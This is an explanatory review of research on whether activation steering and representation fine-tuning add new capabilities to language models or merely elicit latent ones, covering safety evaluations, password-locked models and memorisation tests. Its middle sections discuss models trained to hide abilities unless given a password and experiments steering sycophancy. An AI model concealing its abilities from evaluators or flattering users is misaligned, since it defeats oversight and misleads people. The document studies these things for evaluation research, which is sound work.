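# Whether Representation Interventions Add Capability or Only Elicit Existing Ability

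## What it means to add a capability or to elicit one

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. Pretraining on a very large body of text sets the network's weights, which are billions of numbers, and developers then usually adjust them so that the model follows instructions or does some task well. A representation intervention leaves the weights unchanged and instead changes the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes anew for each text. Some of these interventions raise test scores substantially, and researchers disagree about why. One view is that the model already had the ability, since its weights did not change. The other is that editing the activations can itself add something new to the model.

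### How steering works

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from that vector and adds it back. The model then turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. The vector has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

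Because each layer only reads from the stream and adds to it, anything a researcher adds at layer 10 reaches all the layers after it. The basic steering rule uses this directly:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at some layer and token, v is the steering vector, with the same dimension as h, and α is a number that sets the steering strength. The vector v is the same for every input.

The less compute-intensive way to get v is to calculate it from contrasting prompts, without any training. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the residual stream at one layer for each, and subtracted the second recording from the first. The result is roughly the direction in which the model's processing of the two words differs. They multiplied it by a tuned coefficient and added it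 to the stream while the model continued an unrelated prompt. A vector built by contrasting "weddings" with a blank prompt made GPT-2-XL write about weddings more than 90% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 2% without it. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the difference over many pairs of examples to reduce the effect of any one pair's quirks, and added the average at every token after the user's prompt.

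The other way is gradient descent, which is also used to train whole networks. Researchers start from a random vector, run the model on examples with known answers, and adjust only the vector to reduce the error. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), for instance, the researchers trained v on 50 demonstrations of the model naming one chosen animal in answer to questions about its preferences. They then added the same v at every token and in every layer except the first two and the last two. They raised α as far as they could while keeping the model's output, which was supposed to consist of numbers, in the proper format.

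The usual comparisons are two kinds of weight training, full fine-tuning and LoRA. Full fine-tuning continues gradient descent on all the weights, using examples of the task. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) edits activations, using a small trained function rather than a fixed vector, so the edit can depend on the activation h.

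### Latent, elicited, added

A latent capability is an ability that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. Eliciting it means getting the model to show it while supplying little information about the task. Adding a capability means supplying task-relevant structure that the model lacked, which some papers call "teaching". *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction for fine-tuning, which sometimes brings out structure the model already had and sometimes has to encode predictive structure it lacked. "Little information" has no agreed threshold, so there is no sharp boundary between eliciting and adding, and a real gain may well be a mixture of both.

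The difference matters for safety evaluations. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent capability with little data and compute, whereas having to teach the model a new capability is a higher and more predictable barrier. If evaluators mistake a latent capability for a missing one, they will underestimate what the model can do.

Eliciting a capability is easily mistaken for adding one, because a model that has an ability but doesn't show it can look the same as a model that lacks it. Suppose two models both score 25% on a chemistry test with four options per question, which is what guessing would give. One has learned no chemistry. The other has learned plenty but answers in sentences, and the grading script accepts only a letter. Adding "answer with a single letter" to the prompt raises the second model's score to 80% but doesn't change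 the first's. Donoway and colleagues write that, on demonstrated behaviour alone, a latent capability "may be indistinguishable from an absent one".

The chemistry example is invented, but researchers have measured the same effect. Developmental psychologists have long argued over whether young children fail a task because they lack the ability or because the test itself asks too much of them. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied this idea to language models. They tested analogical reasoning, reflective reasoning, word prediction and grammaticality judgments, each with more and less demanding evaluation methods, and the more demanding methods gave lower scores. The difference was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. Demanding evaluations therefore understate the abilities of weaker models more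 than those of stronger ones, which complicates comparisons between them.

Repeated sampling can reveal abilities that a single-attempt score misses. A model that solves a problem once in two hundred attempts will usually fail on a single try, even though it can produce the solution. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) describes a growing consensus, based on such evidence, that a common form of reinforcement learning (training by reward on the model's own attempts) mostly shifts probability towards solutions the base model could already reach. The evidence is weaker when answers are short, because random guesses can be correct. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand uniform random guesses will include it about 63% of the time without any mathematical ability.

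Another approach is to hide an ability on purpose. Researchers train a model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, then try to recover the ability without the password. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built such models in *The Elicitation Game* and tried several techniques. Fine-tuning worked best. Few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the prompt, and prefilling, which writes the start of the model's answer for it, did reasonably well. Steering was not effective, according to the summary the team posted online, even though the researchers knew the ability was present because they had hidden it themselves. Failing to elicit an ability is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it, at least when the method is steering.

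Password-locked models are an artificial stand-in, though. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) lists several ways they may mislead. The training that creates the hidden ability may make it easier to elicit than an ability the model picked up incidentally in pretraining. The results depend on the strength of the lock as well as the quality of the elicitation method. The setup also covers only abilities that some prompt could reach, which excludes much of what steering researchers hope to find.

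### The argument from frozen weights

The argument that steering can only elicit ability is that training put whatever a model can do into its weights, and steering doesn't change them. The weights must therefore already have held the means to do whatever a steered model does.

Turner and colleagues supply the usual vocabulary for this position. They note that models perform better on a range of benchmarks when told to think "step-by-step" or when shown correct answers to other questions of the same type. They reason that the model could already score higher, but the ability did not emerge until someone found the right intervention. They hypothesise that frontier models have an "elicitation overhang" of abilities and information that nobody yet knows how to bring out, and they propose steering as a way to reduce it.

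Turner and colleagues write of the two kinds of prompt that "these interventions do not supply the LLM with extra task-relevant information" and do not update the algorithm the model implements. Readers sometimes extend this claim to steering vectors, but Turner and colleagues do not. Their description of a steering vector as acting like a "virtual bias term", and so like a parameter, fits the claim poorly. The claim is slightly too strong even for prompts, because solved examples give the model a little information about the task by showing which format to use and how the labels work.

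Goodfire's *Feature steering for reliable and expressive AI engineering* advises developers to fine-tune when they want to add new knowledge to a model, saying that feature steering "doesn't introduce external information". Goodfire is an interpretability company with a commercial interest in steering, and it was advising customers on which tool to use, so the remark is closer to product guidance than to a finding.

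The most direct objection is that a network's function depends on its biases as well as its weights. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum of inputs before computing its output. For example, a unit might have two inputs, each 0 or 1, give each a weight of 1, and fire when the sum plus the bias is above zero. With a bias of −0.5, it fires if either input is on, so it computes OR. With the same weights and a bias of −1.5, it fires only if both are on, so it computes AND. Adding v to the residual stream is the same kind of change, made to thousands of units at once. Turner, a co-author of both steering papers, writes in a 2024 post about the contrastive method that steering modifies one of the model's bias terms, and that fine-tuning could find the same edit by updating that term. Training only the biases can even make a network of frozen random weights useful, and it is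 hard to say in what sense random weights held the ability beforehand.

A simpler problem with the argument from unchanged weights is that prompts don't change the weights either, yet they can add new information. If someone pastes in the rules of a card game invented yesterday, a good model will be able to play it. The general skill of following rules was in the weights, but these particular rules entered the activations through the prompt. Unchanged weights therefore can't rule out that a representation intervention also adds new information through the activations.

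A steering vector is the same for every question, so it cannot contain the answer to a particular sum or the proof of a particular theorem. Defenders of the frozen-weights view can argue that everything that varies with the question must therefore come from the frozen weights. This seems right, and it limits what a vector could add. But it doesn't show that the vector adds nothing new, because a constant shift can still change which function the weights compute, as it did with AND and OR. Choosing between those two functions took one bit of information, which anyone would call elicitation. The case is less clear when researchers train a vector on thousands of labelled answers to choose among an enormous number of possible functions.

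The vector's origin also matters. A contrastive vector is a difference between activations that the model itself produced, so outside information enters only through the choice of prompts. Turner argues in the same post that this makes steering a different kind of operation from fine-tuning. One reply in the discussion below the post suggests, while noting that this may be wrong, that steering shifts something like the model's mood, so that it uses its existing machinery differently, while fine-tuning rewires the machinery. Turner's evidence comes from experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, 8% of free-form answers were sycophantic at the start. Fine-tuning one layer to be more sycophantic raised this to 12.5%, adding a vector built from the same data instead raised it to 22%, and doing both raised it to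 32.5%. If both methods did the same thing, he reasons, fine-tuning first should have removed most of the vector's effect.

Turner calls this one data point. In tests of reducing sycophancy, fine-tuning brought the rate down to 2%, and subtracting the vector as well did not lower it further, though there was little room left to improve. The tests covered models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and on Turner's site, the passage where he hoped for equal success on frontier models is now followed by "I was wrong!" More importantly, sycophancy is a disposition. A chat model that flatters more often has gained no new skill, and neither has a GPT-2 that keeps bringing up weddings. These are clearly examples of elicitation, but gains in mathematics or chess, or recall of a text absent from pretraining, might not be.

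### Four tests

Since frozen weights don't settle the matter, the evidence has to come from somewhere else. Four questions do most of the work:

1. Does a prompt reproduce the gain?
2. Does the method fail on a weaker model?
3. How much information did the method supply?
4. Does it reach the score of full fine-tuning?

If a short prompt gives the same gain as the intervention, that is strong evidence for elicitation, because a sentence or two has little room to teach anything. A long prompt is weaker evidence, since it can teach the model something new. The test is easy to run, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) includes prompting as a baseline in all its experiments. If no prompt works, that is much weaker evidence that the intervention added a capability. Turner and colleagues imagine a model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It may contain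 everything it needs for eloquent mathematics, but no prompt will produce any, because the model correctly predicts that mathematicians write awkwardly. A vector that activated the circuits for eloquence and mathematics together might succeed.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) studies subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs even though those outputs seem unrelated to it. The students picked up capabilities, including letter counting, that no system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) could reproduce. The researchers then trained a steering vector at a single layer on labelled examples of each task. On one task, tested on 3,000 integers, the vector did about as well as the student. Perhaps the model already had the ability and prompts couldn't elicit it, or perhaps the labelled examples taught it the task. The prompt test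 can't distinguish between these explanations.

Trying the method on a weaker model helps, because an edit that only elicits ability should do little where there is less ability to elicit. If it improves a badly trained model as much as a good one, the gain probably comes from the edit. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) makes a careful version of this comparison. The method fine-tunes a suspect model for 100 steps, updating only a random fraction of its parameters and scoring it for the behaviour every ten steps, then does the same to control models of similar size. The researchers believe the controls lack the behaviour, but they could be wrong, which is a weakness of the method. Matching for size is sensible given what Hu and Frank found, because a much smaller model might fail due to the test format and so appear to lack the ability.

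Counting parameters is a first step in applying the information test. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so one steering vector per layer comes to 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.0016% of the model's roughly 8 billion. A LoRA of rank 8 on a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in each layer would need sixteen times as many. At 16 bits per number, the vectors could still hold about 2.1 million bits, enough for some 40,000 words of plain text. That is an upper limit, and they may store much less. The vector trained to favour one animal only needs to specify which animal, which would take five bits if there were 32 candidates.

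The amounts of information measured in elicitation are small. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained and the fully tuned model. *Bits That Count* measures excess description length, an estimate of how much generalisable information a model absorbs in training. It reports that when training elicits a capability rather than teaching it, a few bits from a single example can bring out a large part of the model's maximum performance. However, a small amount of information does not prove elicitation. A 20-digit decimal lock code contains only about 66 bits, but a model that receives it gains an ability that prompting could not have elicited before.

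The comparison with full fine-tuning needs a number, and the usual one is the gap recovered, the share of the difference between the untuned and the fully tuned model that an intervention closes:

gap recovered = (steered score − base score) / (tuned score − base score)

If a base model scores 40 on a test, 80 after full fine-tuning, and 70 with a steering vector, the vector recovers (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 75% of the gap between the base and fine-tuned models. Some papers normalise differently. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* divides the limited run's score by the full run's without subtracting a baseline. On these numbers, that would give 87.5% for the steering vector and 50% for the untouched model. The two measures nearly agree for a hidden behaviour that the untouched model almost never shows, because the baseline is near zero, but they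 can differ widely for benchmark accuracy.

A high figure means that the small edit achieved most of what full fine-tuning did on that test, but both may have elicited an existing ability or both may have taught a new one. A low figure is ambiguous too, because fine-tuning may have taught something that a vector can't encode, or the vector may just be a poor way to elicit an existing ability, as with the password-locked models. The figure is also noisy when the gap between the base and tuned scores is small. If the base score is 78 and the tuned score is 80, one point of measurement error moves the figure by 50 percentage points.

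A test result holds only for the inputs tested. In *Beyond Owls*, one vector matched the student on integers, but on values between the training integers, the vector's R², the share of variation in the correct answers that its predictions explained, fell from 0.39 to 0.11. That was worse than a straight-line fit, while the student did substantially better.

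## Representation fine-tuning: benchmark gains and memorised text

In *ReFT*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024) compared representation fine-tuning (ReFT) with LoRA and other tuning methods on more than 20 datasets. ReFT usually performed better while training far fewer parameters. In an appendix, they also trained an edit of about 4,000 parameters to make a model recite text, including strings of random tokens. The benchmark gains could come from eliciting existing ability, but it is hard to explain the recitation of random tokens that way.

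### How LoReFT edits an activation

The main form of ReFT is LoReFT, short for low-rank linear subspace ReFT. At a chosen layer and token it replaces the activation h with

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R is a matrix with r rows and d columns, where d is the length of h and r, the rank, is a small number such as 8. The rows of R have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so each one marks a direction in activation space. Rh gives the current position of h along those r directions. Wh + b gives the target position, where W has the same shape as R and b has r entries. The expression in brackets is the target position minus the current one, and Rᵀ turns it back into a vector of length d. Adding that vector to h moves it to its target along the r directions and leaves it unchanged in all directions perpendicular to them.

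For example, take d = 3 and r = 1, with R = (1, 0, 0), W = (0, 1, 0), b = 0.5 and h = (2, 3, 1). The current position Rh is 2, and the target Wh + b is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. Rᵀ maps the difference of 1.5 to (1.5, 0, 0), so the edited activation is (3.5, 3, 1). This edit sets the first entry to the second entry plus 0.5. For h = (2, 7, 1), it would give (7.5, 7, 1), whereas adding a steering vector of (1.5, 0, 0) would give (3.5, 7, 1).

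LoReFT's formula comes from interpretability research. To test whether part of an activation encodes a concept, researchers run a model on two inputs and overwrite that part of one activation with the matching part of the other. LoReFT also overwrites part of an activation, but it learns the replacement value from labelled examples by gradient descent, so the value need not be one the model produced on a real input. Unlike a contrastive steering vector, the learned value can therefore carry information from outside the model.

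A simpler variant, DiReFT, uses Φ(h) = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b). It drops the subtraction and the requirement that the rows be perpendicular, trains faster and usually scores a little lower. Wu and colleagues describe it as LoRA applied directly to activations.

In the benchmark experiments, both variants edit the representations of only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, at some or all layers. The model then generates its answer without further edits, but the edited tokens still influence the answer through attention, which passes information between tokens.

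A LoReFT edit of rank r has 2rd + r parameters, where d is the size of the model's hidden state. With r = 8 and d = 4,096, that is 65,544 parameters. One edit in each of LLaMA-7B's 32 layers brings the total to about 2.1 million, or 0.031% of the model. The LoRA in the same comparison trained 0.826%, about 27 times as many. Across all the benchmarks, Wu and colleagues report that LoReFT trains 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. The low end comes from small RoBERTa models and the high end from a half-sized edit on the instruction-following test. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* notes that even at rank 1, LoReFT needs at least twice as many parameters as a steering vector.

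### The benchmark results

For commonsense reasoning, Wu and colleagues trained one set of edits on the combined training sets of eight benchmarks, about 170,000 examples. The questions cover topics such as physical common sense, social situations and grade-school science. The model has to choose the right option without writing out any reasoning.

For arithmetic, they used Math10K, a set of about 10,000 word problems with worked solutions written by a language model. For instruction-following, they trained the base model Llama-2 7B on Ultrafeedback, a collection of highly rated chatbot answers, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model. For GLUE, a set of classification tasks in language understanding, they tuned two much smaller models, RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) and RoBERTa-large (350 million).

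| Test | Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, average accuracy (%) | LLaMA-7B | not listed | 74.7 | 80.2 |
| | LLaMA-13B | not listed | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| | Llama-2 7B | not listed | 77.6 | 81.8 |
| | Llama-3 8B | not listed | 80.8 | 86.6 |
| Arithmetic, average accuracy (%) | LLaMA-7B | not listed | 46.9 | 42.6 |
| | LLaMA-13B | not listed | 51.1 | 49.6 |
| Instruction-following, win rate (%) | Llama-2 7B | 80.9 | 81.5 | 85.6 |
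| GLUE, average score | RoBERTa-base | 85.6 | 84.7 | 84.2 |
| | RoBERTa-large | 88.6 | 88.1 | 88.2 |

LoReFT's lead on commonsense tasks is solid, though smaller against stronger competitors. DoRA, a refinement of LoRA, reached 78.1% on LLaMA-7B and 85.2% on Llama-3 8B, within about two points of LoReFT. LoReFT had trained for more passes through the data than its rivals, but when rerun with a matching number, it still averaged 79.5% on LLaMA-7B. About half of its average lead over DoRA on that model comes from HellaSwag, a test of picking the likeliest ending for a short passage, where LoReFT scored 93.1% and DoRA 84.8%.

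On instruction following, LoReFT beat full fine-tuning by almost five points and came within one point of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When trained on 1,000 examples, a sixty-fourth of the data, it still won 81.9% of comparisons.

On arithmetic, however, LoReFT did worse than LoRA on both models, and worse than most of the other weight-based methods. The gap was widest on GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school problems, where LLaMA-7B scored 26.0% with LoReFT and 37.5% with LoRA. Wu and colleagues suggest that an edit to the prompt has less effect as the answer gets longer, and that the task is harder in general. In their conclusion, they claim the best results on commonsense reasoning, instruction-following and language understanding among methods that train few parameters, but leave out arithmetic.

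The claim about language understanding is also generous. On RoBERTa-base, LoRA and two kinds of adapter (small trained layers inserted into the network) all scored higher than LoReFT. On RoBERTa-large, LoReFT beat LoRA by 0.1 points. In a separate comparison on six of the eight GLUE tasks, LoRA led by three points on RoBERTa-base.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the arithmetic test with the formula reduced to h + Rᵀb, which adds the same vector whatever the input, as a plain steering vector does. The average fell from 42.6% to 31.3% on LLaMA-7B and from 49.6% to 39.5% on LLaMA-13B. Removing the edit's dependence on the activation therefore lowered the average by roughly ten points, although the reduced edit also had only half as many parameters, which may explain some of the drop. A ReFT score is thus a poor guide to how well a steering vector would do.

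### What matching LoRA proves

By matching LoRA, representation fine-tuning shows that a model can reach a given score without any change to its weights. The model may still have gained the ability in training, because both methods learned from the same 170,000 answers.

Each of those answers carries 1 bit if chosen from two options and 2 bits if chosen from four, so together they supply between 170,000 and 340,000 bits. The edit on LLaMA-7B has 2.1 million numbers at 16 bits each, so it could in principle hold about 34 million bits. Both figures are too large to rule out that the edit taught the model something new.

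It is harder to say what the model would have learned. Memorised answers wouldn't help with new test questions, but patterns in the datasets would. For instance, a language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, so part of the jump to 93% may come from spotting machine-written text, though this is a guess. If so, that part of the gain isn't commonsense reasoning, whether the model learned to spot such text in training or already could.

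The tests from the previous section would help, but most of the data they need are missing. Wu and colleagues report neither untuned nor fully tuned scores for the LLaMA models on commonsense or arithmetic, so we can't calculate how much of the gap between the two their method recovers. They also didn't check whether a good prompt closes that gap.

LoReFT came closer to its baselines on larger models. On arithmetic, it trailed LoRA by 4.3 points with the 7-billion-parameter model and by 1.5 points with the 13-billion-parameter one. On GLUE, it trailed full fine-tuning by 1.4 points on the smaller RoBERTa model and by 0.4 on the larger one. This is roughly what we would expect if LoReFT mostly elicits ability, since a better model has more to elicit. But larger models also have longer activations and more layers, so the edit has more parameters too, about 3.3 million on LLaMA-13B compared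 with 2.1 million on LLaMA-7B.

The idea that light tuning mainly brings out existing knowledge predates ReFT. In *BitFit* (2021), Ben Zaken, Goldberg and Ravfogel trained only the bias terms of BERT-style models and came close to full fine-tuning when the training sets were small or medium-sized. They took this as support for the hypothesis that fine-tuning mostly exposes knowledge from pretraining and teaches little new about language. In the GLUE results that Wu and colleagues collected, BitFit trains 0.08% of RoBERTa-base's parameters and averages 82.3, against 85.6 for full fine-tuning. The hypothesis is plausible, but this evidence has the same weakness as the comparison with LoRA, because BitFit was trained on the same labelled examples as full fine-tuning.

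The experiments with very little data give better evidence for elicitation. Wu and colleagues trained a rank-4 edit with 32,772 parameters at a single layer, using five answers from GOODY-2, a chatbot built to refuse almost any question. After less than 30 seconds of training, Llama-2-chat gave cautious, evasive replies to questions outside the training set. Five examples are too few to teach a model how to write evasive prose, so it must already have been able to. However, they show only sample answers and no scores. The instruction-following result with 1,000 examples is similar evidence and includes a score. Llama-2 7B had presumably seen many questions and answers in pretraining, so the examples mostly had to get it to act as the one answering.

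### Newer models

These results are all from 2024, and developers have since replaced the models several times. Later evidence on mathematics is worse for LoReFT. In *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tuned five newer models on 5,000 examples each. The table gives average accuracy on three fairly simple mathematics benchmarks.

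| Model | Untuned | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.6 | 75.0 | 68.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.8 | 85.2 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 91.4 | 92.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.8 | 92.7 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.4 | 93.3 | 86.5 |

On the easier problems, LoReFT made every model worse. LoRA barely changed them, which suggests that these models had little to gain from the examples. On harder competition problems, with a different training set, LoRA lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 16 points and LoReFT lowered it by 26. LoRA most likely lowered the score by pulling the model towards worked solutions in the training data that were no better than its own. LoReFT beat the untuned model in one case, Qwen2.5-Math on the competition problems, where LoReFT scored 75.7, the untuned model 70.6 and LoRA 77.6.

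Liang and colleagues trace the damage to two causes. The first is that tuning makes solutions go wrong from the start. When a tuned model wrote the opening of a solution and the untuned model finished it, longer tuned openings led to lower final accuracy. The second is that tuning interferes with numbers. Earlier work had found that language models represent the size of a number roughly along one direction in the activations. If a probe reads the number from an activation h as P = N·h + d, then adding a vector α to h changes the reading by N·α, and the model calculates with a slightly wrong number. In tests on four-digit addition, a push of more than 0.04 along this direction caused over 5 errors per 1,000 sums. More than 1,000 of the trained edits exceeded that.

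This explanation may not fully apply to LoReFT. It is based on a form of ReFT that rescales and shifts the activation at every token, including generated ones, so errors accumulate as the answer gets longer. LoReFT, as Wu and colleagues designed it, does not modify activations at generated tokens.

As a remedy, Liang and colleagues propose training only on the first part of each solution, limiting the size of the edit, and switching it off after the opening tokens. For all five models, the resulting method beat the untuned model's average on simple mathematics, by 0.1 to 2.4 points. They were promoting a rival to LoReFT and may have tuned LoReFT less carefully than their own method. But their method only nudges the model at the beginning and leaves the reasoning to the frozen weights, which looks a lot like elicitation.

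Reviews of LoReFT have been more favourable. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) rates it well for reliability and generalisation but finds no evidence that it learns better from a few examples than other parameter-efficient tuning methods. Those ratings rest on the 2024 paper, so they are not independent confirmation. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports rank-4 LoReFT as a competitive baseline on AxBench, a benchmark for steering models towards chosen concepts. Getting a model to bring up a concept is much less demanding than getting it to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

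### Memorised text

The memorisation tests used a minimal version of LoReFT. Wu and colleagues set the rank to 1, removed the Wh term, and edited only the last prompt token at one layer. The edit has 4,097 parameters for LLaMA-7B and 5,121 for LLaMA-13B. The prompt was always the same short made-up label, so h at that token was always the same too, and the edit amounted to adding one fixed vector, in effect a steering vector.

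*ReFT: Representation Finetuning for Language Models* reports a test in which a representation edit was trained for 1,000 passes on the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The test measured how much of the text the model reproduced before its first mistake. LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B both recited 2,048 tokens perfectly with the edit at almost any layer. Beyond that length, LLaMA-7B's recall collapsed, perhaps because it had never processed longer texts in pretraining. LLaMA-13B recited up to 2,560 tokens.

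This result is impressive, but it is weak evidence about storage because the book was almost certainly in the models' training data. Wu and colleagues therefore ran two harder versions of the test. Recovery was much worse when they scrambled the order of the words, and both models recovered only about 128 tokens when they replaced the text with random tokens. In another test, they trained one edit to map many different labels to one random token each. It could hold up to 256 such pairs, with near-perfect recall at layer 20 of the larger model.

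How much information is that? LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so specifying one at random takes log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits. That gives:

- 128 random tokens: 128 × 15 ≈ 1,900 bits
- 256 pairs: 256 × 15 ≈ 3,800 bits
- 2,048 tokens of *Alice*: 2,048 × 15 ≈ 31,000 bits, if the text were random

The team's figure for the random string, "over 128 bits", counts each token as one bit and so understates the result by a factor of about 15. At 16 bits per number, the edit on LLaMA-7B could hold 4,097 × 16 ≈ 66,000 bits. All three figures fit within that limit, and the random string takes up about 3% of it.

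Trained networks, though, store much less than 16 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models from scratch on invented biographies and found that they stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. They measured whole models, and nobody has shown that the same ratio holds for edits, but it is the best comparison available. At 2 bits per parameter, 4,097 numbers would store about 8,000 bits. The edits stored 0.5 bits per number for the random string and 0.75 for the 256 pairs on the larger model. Both are below the ratio for whole models. This margin is reassuring because Wu and colleagues chose their training settings by educated guess and think they may have underestimated the capacity.

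*Alice* would need 7.5 bits per number, nearly four times the yardstick, so most of the book can't have come from the edit. An edit has to supply only the part of a text that the model wouldn't have predicted by itself, which is −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p. If the untuned model gave each correct token a probability of 1/8 on average (in the geometric sense), the edit would have to supply 3 bits per token, or about 6,100 bits for 2,048 tokens, which fits comfortably. For a famous book the number is probably lower still. The recital of *Alice* is therefore largely elicitation, with a little new information to start the text off and correct the model where it would have strayed from the text.

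The random string, by contrast, must have come from the edit. Wu and colleagues froze the weights before they presented it, and there is no reason why pretraining should have favoured it over any other string. This refutes the claim that an edit to activations cannot store anything new.

The edit supplies the information needed to produce the memorised text, even though the frozen model could already output any sequence of tokens. There are about 10⁵⁷⁷ sequences of 128 tokens, so selecting one takes about 1,900 bits, all of which are in the edit. A defender of the frozen-weights view could call this selection elicitation, but by that definition typing a novel would elicit it from the typewriter, and the term would no longer distinguish eliciting an ability from adding one.

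The objection still has some merit, because the edit supplies only data and relies on the model to decode it. The edit is a single vector at a single token, and the frozen layers above it turn that vector into 128 tokens in the right order.

Recalling a string is also very different from having a general skill, because the edit only makes the model produce one sequence in response to one prompt. Allen-Zhu and Li distinguish text that a model can only repeat word for word from knowledge that it can use flexibly, for example to answer a question about a person's birthday after training on their biography. Nobody tested flexible use with the random tokens, which have no content to ask about. A skill such as arithmetic has to work on inputs that were not in the training data, and storage capacity doesn't measure that.

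### New facts

Knowledge editing is an intermediate case. It aims to change one fact in a model so that the model can use the new version, without disturbing anything else. *Unlocking Efficient, Scalable, and Continual Knowledge Editing with Basis-Level Representation Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ReFT for this purpose on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tests measured how often the edited model gave the new answer (reliability), whether it still did when the question was rephrased (generality), whether it could use the fact in related questions (portability), and whether unrelated answers stayed the same (locality). For example, if an edit changes who is president of the United States, portability requires that the answer about the first lady change too.

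When ReFT was used to teach one fact at a time, it scored 1.00 for reliability on all three models, both for recent facts and for deliberately false ones, which the models could hardly have learned in pretraining. For recent facts, portability was only 0.54 to 0.62, so the models reliably repeated a new fact but could use it in related questions a little more than half the time. AdaLoRA, a weight-based method, scored 0.58 to 0.65 on the same test, so the problem isn't specific to methods that edit activations.

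When Liu and colleagues added 1,000 facts one after another, reliability fell to 0.58 on Llama 2 7B, 0.48 on Llama 3 8B and 0.50 on Gemma 7B. AdaLoRA's reliability fell to 0.00 on all three. The edit on Llama 2 probably had enough space for the facts. Its 393,264 parameters could hold nearly 800,000 bits at 2 bits each, while a thousand five-token answers would take about 75,000 bits even if the tokens were random.

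Interference is a better explanation, and Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about it. They assume that a fact corresponds to a point in activation space and that the model still gets the fact right after small movements around that point. Suppose an edit has to move a fact from h₀ to a target t, 10 units away, and the model still gets it right within 1 unit of either point. Rephrased questions produce activations within 1 unit of h₀, and the edit generalises only if all of them land within 1 unit of t. LoReFT is affine (linear plus a constant), so an edit that doesn't spread these points apart can't spread more distant ones apart either. Now suppose an unrelated fact is 3 units from h₀, and the model gets it right only if it moves by no more than 2 units. The edit puts it within 3 units of t. It started at least 7 units from t, so it has moved at least 4, and the model gets it wrong.

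In practice, an edit strong enough to teach a fact and smooth enough to cover rephrasings will overwrite some neighbouring facts. A plain steering vector does worse because it moves every activation by the same amount. Liu and colleagues' method weights each direction according to the input, so the edit is no longer linear. After 1,000 edits on Llama 2, it kept 98% of unrelated answers intact, compared with 73% for ReFT, but its reliability was only slightly better, at 0.63. Activation edits can add facts, but so far only one at a time and with side effects, and the model makes only partial use of them.

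### Traits and biographies

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about knowledge. They computed contrastive steering vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, using 200 examples per behaviour, and added them at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they showed the intended behaviour, and Bas and Novak compared these scores with those from telling the model what to be.

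Steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits such as extraversion (90.8 vs. 87.9) but much lower on public figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing (51.4 vs. 89.1). Bas and Novak conclude that steering changes dispositions but can't inject propositional knowledge. For example, a "Marie Curie vector" may change the style of an answer but doesn't bring up the facts of her life.

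The first half of this claim is convincing and fits the earlier work on sycophancy, but the second half doesn't follow from the experiment. The prompted model scored 89.1 as a public figure, so whatever it needed for the impersonation was already in the weights. The steering vector only had to elicit that knowledge, and it failed. As with the password-locked models, this is a failure of elicitation and doesn't show whether steering can add capability.

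The scores also measure resemblance, as judged by another model, and nobody checked whether the biographical details were right. Stock characters such as pirates, which depend more on vocabulary than on facts, did badly too, scoring 67.1 against 88.7 for prompting. Any complicated persona may be hard to capture in one direction. The steered answers were also less coherent in general, averaging 49.3 for coherence across all the behaviours, compared with about 88 for prompting, so some of the public figures may have lost points because the text was incoherent.

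Bas and Novak acknowledge that their study covers only one model and one layer. All of their vectors were contrastive, so they could hold very little outside information. Wu and colleagues' vector could hold 128 random tokens because they trained it on the exact text they wanted the model to reproduce. Nobody has yet trained a vector this way on Marie Curie's biography and then questioned the model about her life.

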